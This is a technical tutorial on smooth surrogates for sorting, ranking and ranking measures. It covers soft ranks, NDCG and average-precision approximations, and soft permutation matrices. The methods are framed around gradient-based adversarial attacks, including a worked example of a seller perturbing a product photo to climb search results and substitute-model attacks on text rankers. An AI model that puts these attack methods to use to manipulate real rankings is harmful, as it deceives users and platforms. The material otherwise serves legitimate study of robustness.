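# Differentiable surrogates for sorting and ranking, and gradient-based attacks on ranked outputs

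## Why a ranking gives no gradient, and how a gradient attack works

Most search engines, online shops and image-retrieval systems rank their results in two steps. A model gives each item a score, and the system then sorts the items from highest score to lowest. Developers usually train the model by gradient descent. They compute how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, a number that is low when the model does well, and move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The sorting step blocks this procedure because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the order unchanged. Differentiable surrogates are smooth functions that replace the sorting step, or a quality measure computed from the order, so that gradient descent has a slope to follow.

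People who attack ranking systems face the same obstacle as developers. Attackers change the input (a product photograph, for example) instead of the parameters, but they also need to know which small change helps, and they can't learn this from the exact ranking.

### Scores, sorted values and ranks

Suppose three items, A, B and C, have scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Sorting returns the scores in descending order, (2.0, 1.0, 0.9). The argsort returns the items in that order, (A, B, C). An item's rank is its position in that order, so A has rank 1, B rank 2 and C rank 3. Top-k selection keeps the items whose rank is at most k, so the top 2 are A and B.

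The argsort and the ranks are identical in this example only because the items are already in order. If C's score rises to 2.1, the argsort becomes (C, A, B), or (3, 1, 2) by item number, while the ranks of A, B and C become (2, 3, 1). The ranks are the inverse permutation of the argsort, which is how *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) defines them. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (Cuturi, Teboul and Vert, 2019) instead sorts in ascending order, so rank 1 belongs to the smallest value.

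A permutation matrix expresses all of this in one object. It is a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Row $i$ has its 1 in the column of the item that takes position $i$. With C at 2.1,

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\begin{pmatrix}2.0\\1.0\\2.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.1\\2.0\\1.0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

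Multiplying the scores by $P$ sorts them, and multiplying the positions by its transpose gives the ranks. A second way to write a rank needs no matrix. An item's rank is one plus the number of items that beat it:

$$r_i = 1+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\{s_j>s_i\},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of item $i$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At a score of 0.9, C loses to both A and B, so its rank is 1 + 2 = 3. Most of the smooth approximations in the literature start from one of these two forms.

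### Why sorting has a slope and ranking has none

Hold A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, and let C's score $x$ vary.

| C's score | Sorted values | Ranks of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.0 | 2.0, 1.0, $x$ | 1, 2, 3 |
| between 1.0 and 2.0 | 2.0, $x$, 1.0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| above 2.0 | $x$, 2.0, 1.0 | 2, 3, 1 |

The sorted values contain $x$ itself, so in each row of the table exactly one of them rises one-for-one with C's score while the others stay fixed. Each sorted value is therefore a piecewise linear function of $x$, with a kink where two scores meet. Blondel and colleagues point out that, away from ties, the sort's matrix of derivatives is the permutation matrix. Gradient descent works quite well on such functions. In a regression experiment where they sorted the prediction errors and ignored the largest ones, the exact sort worked well on every dataset they tried, and smoothing it helped only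 in some cases.

The ranks column does not contain $x$. C's rank is 3 at scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.999, changes to 2 as the score passes 1.0, and stays at 2 until the score passes 2.0. Rank is therefore a piecewise constant function of the score. Its derivative is zero on every flat stretch and undefined at the jumps, which occur only at ties. Ties make up a vanishingly small share of all possible score vectors, so an optimiser is almost always on a flat stretch, where the derivative is zero in every direction.

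The ranking is flat because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization* (2025) states formally that applying any strictly increasing function to all the scores leaves the ranks unchanged. For example, doubling the three scores, or replacing each by its exponential, leaves A first, B second and C third. The ranks therefore discard the gap of 0.1 between C and B, which an optimiser needs.

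Standard software does not fix this. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists comparisons, indexing and sorting among the operations whose gradients are zero or undefined in JAX and PyTorch, the two main libraries for computing gradients automatically. A program that uses these operations runs without an error message and returns a gradient full of zeros. Researchers call the exact operations hard (hard sort, hard rank, hard top-k) and their smooth replacements soft.

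### Measures of a whole list

A ranking measure scores a whole list, such as a search engine's results, usually against relevance labels that people have assigned. Suppose A has relevance grade 2, B has grade 1 and C has grade 0, so the model's order A, B, C is correct.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, gives credit for each relevant item and discounts the credit as the item slips down the list. With $y_i$ for the grade of item $i$, the usual form, which Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021), in *NeuralNDCG*, also adopt, is

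$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i:\,r_i\le k}\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+r_i)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\text{largest possible DCG@}k}.$$

The grades 2, 1 and 0 give gains of 3, 1 and 0. In the order A, B, C, the DCG at 3 is 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 0 = 3.631. No order has a higher DCG, so the NDCG is 1. If C's score rises to 1.01, B and C swap. B's gain moves to position 3, where the discount is $\log_2 4 = 2$, so the DCG falls to 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the NDCG falls to 3.5/3.631 = 0.964.

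Average precision works with labels of just two kinds, relevant and irrelevant. Precision at position $m$ is the share of relevant items among the first $m$. Average precision, in the textbook account of Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, takes the precision at the position of each relevant item and averages:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{m\in R}\mathrm{Precision@}m,$$

where $R$ is the set of ranks that relevant items hold. Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings, $r$ and a reference ranking $r^{*}$, through the squared differences between ranks. For $n$ items without ties,

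$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i (r_i-r^{*}_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The hit ratio, common in work on recommenders, is the bluntest of the four. *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (2025) defines it as the share of users whose one target item appears among the first $k$:

$$\mathrm{HR@}k=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbf{1}\{r(i_u)\le k\},$$

with $U$ the set of users and $i_u$ the target item of user $u$. Counting A and B as relevant, taking A, B, C as the reference order and B as the target of a single user, the same swap has very different effects:

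| Measure | Order A, B, C | Order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG at 3 | 1 | 0.964 |
| Average precision | 1 | 0.833 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hit ratio at 2 | 1 | 0 |

An attack that achieves this one swap is therefore a near-total failure when measured by NDCG but a complete success when measured by hit ratio. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, advises using NDCG or average precision when users see the results directly, and recall (the share of all relevant items that reach the top $k$) when a second model will reorder them. The same advice applies to reporting the damage from an attack.

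All four measures depend on the scores only through the ranks, so they are flat wherever the ranks are. By the chain rule, the derivative of NDCG with respect to a score is a sum of products, each containing the derivative of some rank with respect to that score, which is zero. As C's score rises from 0.9 to 0.999, every number in the middle column stays the same. Developers have long trained on other losses for this reason, and Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski criticize those losses as only loosely related to the measures developers later use to evaluate the model.

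### A gradient attack, step by step

An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an input, chosen to make a model's output wrong. The attacker first sets the bound, which for images is usually a maximum change of $\varepsilon$ to any pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 allows a change of about eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which a viewer will rarely notice. The attacker then chooses a loss that falls as the output gets closer to what they want. The attack is the optimisation problem of finding the perturbation within the bound that minimises this loss.

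Projected gradient descent, PGD for short, is the standard way to solve it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack on image classifiers. Each round has two parts:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back inside the bound. When the bound applies to each pixel separately, this means clipping any pixel that has moved too far. Mądry and colleagues increase the classifier's training loss, so their formula has a plus where this one has a minus. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size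 $\varepsilon$.

Suppose C is a product photo with two pixels, and changing them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ gives it the score $0.9+2\delta_1-\delta_2$. The seller of C wants to overtake B and changes each pixel by 0.02 per step, up to a total of 0.05. The seller uses the score gap $s_B-s_C$, which starts at 0.1, as the loss. Its gradient is $(-2, 1)$, so the first step raises the first pixel by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02, which increases C's score to 0.96. The second step increases it to 1.02, past B. The third step would bring the total change in each pixel to 0.06, so the change is clipped to 0.05, and C finishes with a score of 1.05 and rank 2.

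The seller could do this only with access to the model's gradients, which makes it a white-box attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and justifies studying such a strong attacker as a test of the worst case. A black-box attacker has no such knowledge and can typically only send inputs and observe outputs; gray-box attacks lie in between. Some black-box attackers receive the model's numerical scores and can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. Others receive only the final decision, which makes the attack harder, and ranking systems in use tend to be closer to this case. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists the obstacles on a commercial image search: no gradients, rarely any scores, a list cut off after the first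 $N$ results, and a limit on how many queries an attacker can send without being noticed.

### What happens when the loss is a hard rank

The seller earns money from C's position rather than the score gap, so the natural loss is C's rank. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) starts with this problem, minimising the rank of a chosen image over all perturbations within the bound, but notes that nobody can solve it directly because ranks are discrete.

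In the two-pixel example, C's rank is 3 at the original photo and stays 3 under any sufficiently small change to either pixel. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and because the sign of zero is zero, neither the first step nor any later one changes the photo. PGD returns the original photo even though a successful perturbation lies two steps away, well within the bound. A larger $\alpha$ does not help, because it multiplies zero.

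Random restarts help a little, but only by luck. If PGD starts from a random point within the bound, C may already be ahead of B there, which happens for one start in sixteen in this example. Otherwise PGD makes no progress, because the gradient is zero at the new starting point too. Guessing like this does far worse with thousands of pixels, because random changes mostly cancel one another while gradient steps add up. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is their main evidence that PGD is about as strong as any attack using only gradients. But they measured cross-entropy, a smooth classification loss, so their result is not evidence that PGD works on a flat loss.

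A black-box attacker who sees only positions has a similar problem. Changing the first pixel by 0.02 raises C's score from 0.9 to 0.94, but the returned list is still A, B, C, so the attacker sees no effect.

One remedy is to smooth the rank by replacing each yes-or-no comparison in the counting formula with a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1, so that C's smoothed rank begins to improve before C overtakes another item. The other is to drop the rank and restate the goal as inequalities between scores. "C above B" means $s_C>s_B$, and a loss such as $\max(0, s_B-s_C)$ measures the size of any violation. The score gap in the worked example was a loss of this second kind, and Zhou and colleagues used the same approach in their 2020 attacks.

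Either replacement is a surrogate loss, a function with useful gradients that the optimiser works on in place of a ranking measure or constraint that has none. Paulus and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call a soft surrogate. It must be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, it must avoid extended regions of zero derivative, and it must approach the original function as a smoothness parameter, the temperature, falls to zero. The second requirement is the one that matters here, because the hard rank is already differentiable almost everywhere. A smoothed rank can also meet the third, but the inequality loss cannot, because it has no temperature and never becomes a rank. An attacker who uses the inequality loss assumes that satisfying the inequalities will produce the intended position.

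### Two things called "surrogate"

Attack papers also use "surrogate" for a model that imitates the target. A black-box attacker who cannot obtain the target's gradients can train such an imitation, compute a white-box attack on it, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. *PRADA* (2022) and *EMPRA* (2024), both attacks on neural text-ranking models, call the imitation a surrogate model. NIST uses both "substitute" and "surrogate model" in a single passage. The 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues distinguishes the two ideas, using "substitute model" for the imitation and "surrogate objective" for the loss, although its black-box objective is a count of correctly ordered pairs and has no gradient either. Here, the imitation is always called a substitute model, and "surrogate" always refers to a loss.

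An attack can need both a surrogate loss and a substitute model. *PRADA* sends queries to the target, labels the top $k$ documents of each returned list as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, and trains the language model BERT on these labels as a substitute. The training uses a hinge loss, a surrogate loss that penalises the substitute whenever a relevant document fails to outscore an irrelevant one by a set margin. The attack can then fail in two ways. The surrogate loss can fall without changing the item's hard rank on the substitute, in which case a better loss might help. The item can also rise on the substitute but not on the target, a risk that *EMPRA* raises about documents tailored to one particular substitute. A smoother loss will not by itself close this gap between the two models.

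## Ranks counted by smooth pairwise comparisons

The simplest soft rank keeps the counting formula, one plus the number of items that score higher, but replaces each yes-or-no comparison with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

$$\tilde r_i = 1+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j-s_i}{\tau}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

An item far ahead of item $i$ adds almost 1 to the soft rank, an item far behind adds almost 0, and a tied item adds one half. The temperature $\tau$ sets what counts as far. For the running example, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the soft ranks are:

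| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.519 | 2.206 | 2.275 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 2.269 | 2.731 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 |

Each row sums to 6, like the exact ranks, because the two sigmoids for any pair add up to 1. At temperature 1, the three ranks shift towards their average of 2.

Qin, Liu and Li (2009) proved in *A general approximation framework for direct optimization of information retrieval measures* that, for $n$ items, a soft rank differs from the exact rank by less than $(n-1)/(e^{\delta/\tau}+1)$, where $\delta$ is the gap between the item's score and the nearest other score, and $\tau$ is the temperature. For C at temperature 0.1, the bound is 0.54 and the actual error is 0.27. The bound shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, but it is weak for any item whose score is close to another's.

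### Which pairs supply the gradient

The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$. Writing $\sigma_{ij}$ for the sigmoid that compares item $j$ with item $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \tilde r_i}{\partial s_i}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma_{ij}(1-\sigma_{ij}),\qquad \frac{\partial \tilde r_i}{\partial s_j}=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\sigma_{ij}(1-\sigma_{ij}).$$

Raising an item's own score lowers its rank number, and raising a rival's score increases it. Each pair contributes most when the two scores are equal, where the term is $1/(4\tau)$. At a gap of five temperatures the term has fallen to less than 3% of that peak. The slope of C's soft rank with respect to its own score therefore comes from different rivals at different temperatures:

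| Temperature | Slope from A (gap 1.1) | Slope from B (gap 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.187 | −0.249 |
| 0.1 | −0.0002 | −1.966 |
| 0.01 | about 0 | −0.0045 |

At temperature 0.1, nearly all of the slope comes from B, the item that C could overtake. At 0.01, even B is too far from C to add much slope, so the soft rank is almost as flat as the hard rank.

This is enough to restart the stalled attack on the product photo, where changing two pixels by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ gives C a score of $0.9+2\delta_1-\delta_2$. At temperature 0.1, the gradient of C's soft rank with respect to those pixels is (−3.93, 1.97). PGD therefore raises the first pixel and lowers the second, as it did when the loss was the score gap.

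The results agree because, when an attack changes only one item's score for one query, the gradient of the soft rank is the gradient of that score multiplied by a negative number. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, so maximising the score would work just as well. The soft rank is useful when one perturbation has to work for several queries or move several items, because it gives more weight to comparisons where a small change in score will change the order.

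Taking the sign of the gradient also keeps PGD moving when gradients are very small, provided they don't round to zero. In single-precision arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17. Software that computes the derivative as $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ then returns zero, and PGD stalls again.

### NDCG and average precision from soft ranks

To turn soft ranks into a training objective, Qin and colleagues first rewrite each ranking measure as a sum over documents instead of positions. Every term then contains a document's rank, which they replace with its soft rank. For NDCG the result is ApproxNDCG:

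$$\mathrm{ApproxNDCG}=\frac{1}{\text{largest possible DCG}}\sum_i\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\tilde r_i)}.$$

In the running example, the exact NDCG is 1, while ApproxNDCG is 0.987 at temperature 0.1 and 0.784 at temperature 1. When C overtakes B with a score of 1.01, the exact value drops abruptly to 0.964, while ApproxNDCG at temperature 0.1 decreases smoothly to 0.978.

Measures that stop at position $k$, such as NDCG at $k$ or the hit ratio, also need a soft version of the test "is the rank at most $k$?". Qin and colleagues use a second sigmoid, $\sigma(\beta(k+0.5-\tilde r_i))$, centered halfway between positions $k$ and $k+1$. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski object that this approximates an approximation, so the errors compound. The running example supports their objection. At temperature 1, all three soft ranks are below 2.5, and with $\beta=10$ the test counts all three items as at least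 90% inside the top 2. Their NeuralNDCG, like the related PiRank, smooths the permutation matrix instead.

Average precision needs two ranks for each relevant item. The precision at that item's position is its rank among the relevant items divided by its rank among all items. Brown, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth-AP*, replace both with sigmoid sums:

$$\mathrm{SmoothAP}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\frac{1+\sum_{j\in P,\,j\neq i}\sigma_{ij}}{1+\sum_{j\in P,\,j\neq i}\sigma_{ij}+\sum_{j\in N}\sigma_{ij}},$$

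where $P$ holds the relevant items and $N$ the irrelevant ones. The earlier ApproxAP of Qin and colleagues compares soft ranks with one another in the numerator and so needs the second sigmoid. Smooth-AP compares scores throughout and has a single temperature.

Brown and colleagues tuned that temperature on face retrieval, where the scores are cosine similarities between −1 and 1. Mean average precision on the VGGFace2 test set was 0.824 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.844 at 0.01 and 0.839 at 0.001. At 0.01, only pairs whose scores are within about 0.1 of each other get a noticeable gradient. They suggest that this is enough when a training batch is large, since a larger batch contains more close pairs. They logged the share of pairs with a noticeable gradient, and it rose with batch size.

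At lower temperatures, the surrogate also has more of the exact measure's local optima, points where every small change makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Qin and colleagues trained ApproxNDCG on one part of OHSUMED, a collection of medical search queries, at several settings of $1/\tau$. Starting from a single random point, they reached a training NDCG at 5 of 0.485 with $1/\tau=100$ and 0.479 with $1/\tau=300$. With 100 random restarts, the lower temperature did better, reaching 0.507 compared with 0.486. An attacker who lowers the temperature to get closer to the real rank will probably need more restarts too.

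### SoftRank: noise in the scores

A sigmoid is one way to soften a comparison. Taylor, Guiver and colleagues (2008), in *SoftRank*, reached a similar formula by treating the scores as uncertain, and their patent, *Optimization of Discontinuous Rank Metrics* (2011), sets out the steps. Each score $s_i$ becomes the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and all the distributions share one standard deviation $\eta$. The difference between two such scores is also Gaussian, so the probability that item $j$ beats item $i$ is

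$$\pi_{ji}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-s_i}{\sqrt2\,\eta}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. Adding up the probabilities of losing gives the expected rank. With $\eta=0.1$, B beats C with probability 0.76, and the expected ranks of A, B and C are 1.00, 2.24 and 2.76.

SoftRank goes further and computes a probability for every position an item might take. It starts with the item alone in first place and adds rivals one at a time:

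$$p_i^{\text{new}}(r)=p_i^{\text{old}}(r-1)\,\pi_{ji}+p_i^{\text{old}}(r)\,(1-\pi_{ji}).$$

Against each new rival, the item either loses and drops one place, or wins and keeps its rank. After comparisons with A and B, C has rank 3 with probability 0.76 and rank 2 with probability 0.24. The SoftNDCG objective averages the NDCG discount over the possible ranks, weighted by these probabilities, while ApproxNDCG applies the discount to the expected rank. For B, the average discount is 0.600 and the discount at the expected rank is 0.590.

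The recursion treats the contests as independent, but a high draw for C helps it against both A and B. The expected ranks are still exact, because expectations add up whether or not events are independent, but the probabilities of individual positions are approximate. The recursion's running time grows with the cube of the number of items, and Qin and colleagues measured about 10 seconds per training iteration on OHSUMED, against less than half a second for ApproxNDCG. Taylor and colleagues reduce the running time by using the recursion only for items near the top and bottom of the list and a normal approximation for the rest.

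### LambdaRank: a gradient without a loss

In *Learning to Rank with Non-Smooth Cost Functions*, Burges, Ragno and Le specify the gradient directly instead of defining a smooth measure. Their method, LambdaRank, starts with the pairwise loss $\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ for each pair in which item $i$ is more relevant than item $j$. The gradient of this loss has size $\sigma(s_j-s_i)$, which LambdaRank multiplies by the change in NDCG from swapping the two items in the current order.

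| Pair | Size of pair gradient | NDCG change from a swap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.269 | 0.203 | 0.055 |
| A and C | 0.250 | 0.413 | 0.103 |
| B and C | 0.475 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

The weights put most of the emphasis on keeping A above C, because swapping those two would lower NDCG the most. Without the weights, the close pair B and C would dominate.

The pair gradient also works better than the slope of a soft rank when a pair is badly out of order. As the gap grows in the wrong direction, the pair gradient approaches 1, whereas the slope of the sigmoid approaches 0. However, nobody wrote down the function LambdaRank minimises, which makes its relation to NDCG hard to analyse, as Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski point out.

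### The cost of all pairs, and a histogram that avoids them

Soft ranks for all $n$ items require $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or about half a million for 1,000 items and 500 billion for a million. In a training batch, these comparisons take little time. Brown and colleagues timed Smooth-AP on batches of 112 images at 6.6 milliseconds per iteration, against 705 milliseconds for the neural network itself. An attacker who wants to move a single item needs only that item's $n-1$ comparisons.

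For longer lists there is a cheaper form of average precision that sorts nothing and compares no pairs. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, use it to attack systems that match photographs of the same person. Their system orders images by distance from a query, with the nearest first, and all distances lie between 0 and 2. They place $b$ bin centres at equal intervals of $\Delta=2/(b-1)$ along this range. An image at distance $d$ gives bin $k$ the weight

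$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{|d-(k-1)\Delta|}{\Delta}\right),$$

so each image splits a total weight of 1 between the two nearest centres. Precision at a bin is the cumulative weight of relevant images up to that bin divided by the cumulative weight of all images. Average precision is then the average of these values, weighted by the relevant weight in each bin.

Suppose the centres are 0.5 apart, the relevant images A and B lie at distances 0.2 and 0.6, and the irrelevant image C lies at 0.7.

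| Bin centre | Relevant weight | Total weight | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6/0.6 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8/2.4 = 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0/3.0 = 0.667 |

The estimate is (0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.667)/2 = 0.817, while the exact value is 1. The bins are too wide to separate B from C. Moving C out to 0.8 increases the estimate to 0.858, so the estimate has a gradient even though the order has not changed.

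Brown and colleagues criticise FastAP, a related histogram loss, because its linear interpolation can reward changes in distance that don't alter the order. Sigmoids have the same fault to a lesser degree. In the running example, doubling all three scores leaves the order unchanged but increases ApproxNDCG at temperature 1 from 0.784 to 0.877.

### Approximations and upper bounds

Such gains without any reordering are possible because ApproxNDCG, Smooth-AP and the histogram are approximations, which stay near the exact measure but may lie above or below it. Other surrogates are upper bounds on the true loss (for example, 1 − AP), so they never fall below it. *Direct Optimization of Evaluation Measures in Learning to Rank* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2010) studies this family. The hinge $\max(0,\,1+s_j-s_i)$ is a simple member, since it is at least 1 whenever item $j$ wrongly beats item $i$ and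 never negative otherwise.

If an upper bound falls to 0.1, the true loss is at most 0.1, a guarantee that an approximation doesn't give. But a very loose bound can fall a long way without showing that the true loss is low. Qin and colleagues suspect that looseness explains why two bound-based methods had lower mean average precision than ApproxAP on a web search benchmark (0.228 and 0.245, against 0.283).

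*Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* (Ramzi, Thome and colleagues, 2021) gives a small case in which Smooth-AP goes wrong. An irrelevant image ranks first, followed by two relevant images with scores 0.13 and 0.14 lower, and the temperature is 0.01. The exact average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.583, a loss of 0.417. The Smooth-AP loss is 0.403, which is lower than the exact loss.

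The only useful change would be to bring the relevant images above the irrelevant one. But their scores are 13 and 14 times the temperature away from its score, so those gaps supply almost no gradient. Nearly all of the gradient comes from the gap of 0.01 between the two relevant images. Smooth-AP is highest when these two are tied, so gradient descent raises the lower score and reduces the higher one. The surrogate loss falls from 0.403 to 0.400, while the true loss stays at 0.417.

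Ramzi and colleagues' replacement, SupAP, makes two changes. It keeps the hard count for an item's rank among the relevant items, so relevant items no longer pull against each other. For comparisons with irrelevant items, where $t$ is the irrelevant score minus the relevant one, it replaces the sigmoid with

$$H^-(t)=\begin{cases}\sigma(t/\tau) & t<0\\ \sigma(t/\tau)+0.5 & 0\le t\le\delta\\ \rho\,(t-\delta)+\sigma(\delta/\tau)+0.5 & t>\delta.\end{cases}$$

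This function is never below the hard 0-or-1 comparison, so SupAP is an upper bound on the loss. Beyond $\delta$, which Ramzi and colleagues set to about 0.05, the function is a straight line with slope $\rho=100$, so a badly misplaced item still gets a nonzero gradient. In the small case above, the gradient now pushes both relevant images up and the irrelevant one down.

The bound is far from tight there. An irrelevant image 0.13 ahead counts as almost ten irrelevant images, and the SupAP loss is about 0.88, while the true loss is 0.417. SupAP also jumps by design when two items cross, so it fails the continuity requirement that Paulus and colleagues set for a soft surrogate. Its advantage is that its gradient gives a useful direction at every wrong ordering, but a falling SupAP loss alone doesn't prove that the ranking has improved.

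### Why average precision over a mini-batch is biased

All these losses can also miss ranking errors between images in different batches, because developers compute them on small random batches during training instead of on the whole collection. Suppose one batch holds a relevant image with score 0.9 and an irrelevant one with score 0.8, and another holds a relevant image with score 0.5 and an irrelevant one with score 0.4. Average precision is 1 in each batch. In the combined list, the irrelevant image at 0.8 ranks above the relevant image at 0.5, and average precision falls to 0.833.

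Average precision computed on batches tends to be too high because each relevant item is compared with only a few of the items competing with it. Averaging over more batches of the same size does not remove this bias. A plain rank is easier to estimate because it is a sum. An attacker can count the competing items ranked ahead in a random sample and scale that count up to the full database. This scaling does not work for average precision because it divides one rank by another.

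Ramzi and colleagues reduce the bias with a calibration loss that penalises any relevant item scoring below 0.9 and any irrelevant item scoring above 0.6. If every batch satisfies both limits, every relevant item outranks every irrelevant one across the whole collection. They call the combination of SupAP and calibration ROADMAP, and tested each part by training the same network with batches of 64 images. The figures are average precision in per cent, computed over the first $R$ results, where $R$ is the number of relevant images for the query:

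| Dataset | Smooth-AP | SupAP | ROADMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 23.9 | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| Stanford Online Products | 54.6 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| INaturalist (plants and animals) | 20.7 | 21.3 | 25.1 |

SupAP adds 0.6 or 0.7 points on each dataset. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the upper bound from that of the repaired gradients, because SupAP introduces both at once. Calibration matters far more on INaturalist, the largest of the three datasets, where a batch is the smallest fraction of the whole. Its benefit there also falls from 3.3 points with batches of 32 images to 0.6 with batches of 384, as expected from the bias.

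## Soft permutation matrices

A soft permutation matrix gives an approximate item for each position in the sorted list. A program needs this whenever it uses the list after sorting, such as to add up the gain at each position or pass the ordered items to another model. Soft ranks built from pairwise comparisons instead give an approximate position for each item, and Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020) note in *SoftSort* that there is no easy way to derive one from the other.

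### What the relaxation keeps

Multiplying by a permutation matrix places one entry in each position, so the same matrix can sort the scores, the relevance gains or a table of item descriptions. But like the ranks, the matrix changes only when two scores cross. A soft permutation matrix avoids this by letting its entries take any value between 0 and 1, so position 1 might hold 60% of A and 40% of B.

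If every row still sums to 1, each position holds a weighted average of items. If every column also sums to 1, each item is used exactly once in total, and the matrix is called doubly stochastic. If only the rows sum to 1, a soft list can contain 1.2 copies of one item and 0.8 of another.

Doubly stochastic matrices have a different weakness, which Swezey, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *PiRank*, illustrate with this example:

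$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.9&0.1\\0.5&0.01&0.49\\0.5&0.09&0.41\end{pmatrix}$$

Taking the largest entry in each row selects item 2, then item 1, then item 1 again, and item 3 never appears. Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, therefore drop the condition on columns and require each row to have its largest entry in a different column. The largest entries then always give a valid order. This also allows straight-through training, in which the program computes the loss with the hard matrix but uses the derivatives of the soft one.

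### NeuralSort

The method of Grover and colleagues, NeuralSort, starts from an identity for the sum of the $k$ largest scores. Writing $s_{[i]}$ for the $i$-th largest score,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{[i]}=\min_{\lambda}\Big(\lambda k+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(s_i-\lambda,0)\Big).$$

In the running example, A, B and C have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. With $k=2$, setting $\lambda=2.0$ gives 4.0, $\lambda=1.0$ gives 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, and $\lambda=0.9$ gives 1.8 + 1.1 + 0.1 = 3.0. The minimum is 3.0, the sum of the two largest scores, and every $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 1.0 attains it. In general, every $\lambda$ from $s_{[k+1]}$ to $s_{[k]}$ attains the minimum.

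The same identity, applied to the negated scores and their $n-k+1$ largest entries, produces the expression $\lambda(k-1-n)+\sum_i\max(\lambda-s_i,0)$. Its minimum extends from $s_{[k]}$ up to $s_{[k-1]}$. When all scores are distinct, the two intervals share only the point $s_{[k]}$, so the sum of the two expressions has its minimum exactly there. That sum simplifies to

$$\lambda(2k-1-n)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i-\lambda|.$$

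With the sign reversed, the item at position $k$ is the item $j$ with the largest value of

$$c_{kj}=(n+1-2k)\,s_j-\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i-s_j|.$$

The first term favours high scores at early positions and low scores at late ones. At the middle position it is zero, so that position favours the item with the smallest total distance to the others, which is the median.

The hard sort picks the largest $c_{kj}$ in each row. NeuralSort replaces that choice with a softmax, which exponentiates the numbers and divides each by their total:

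$$\hat P_{kj}=\frac{\exp(c_{kj}/\tau)}{\sum_{l}\exp(c_{kl}/\tau)}.$$

For position 1 in the example, the values of $c$ are 1.9, 0.9 and 0.6. At temperature 1, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.61, 0.22 and 0.17.

### SoftSort

Prillo and Eisenschlos reach a similar matrix without the identity. They sort the scores exactly, then give each item a weight that depends on its distance from the $k$-th sorted score:

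$$\hat P_{kj}=\frac{\exp(-|s_{[k]}-s_j|/\tau)}{\sum_{l}\exp(-|s_{[k]}-s_l|/\tau)}.$$

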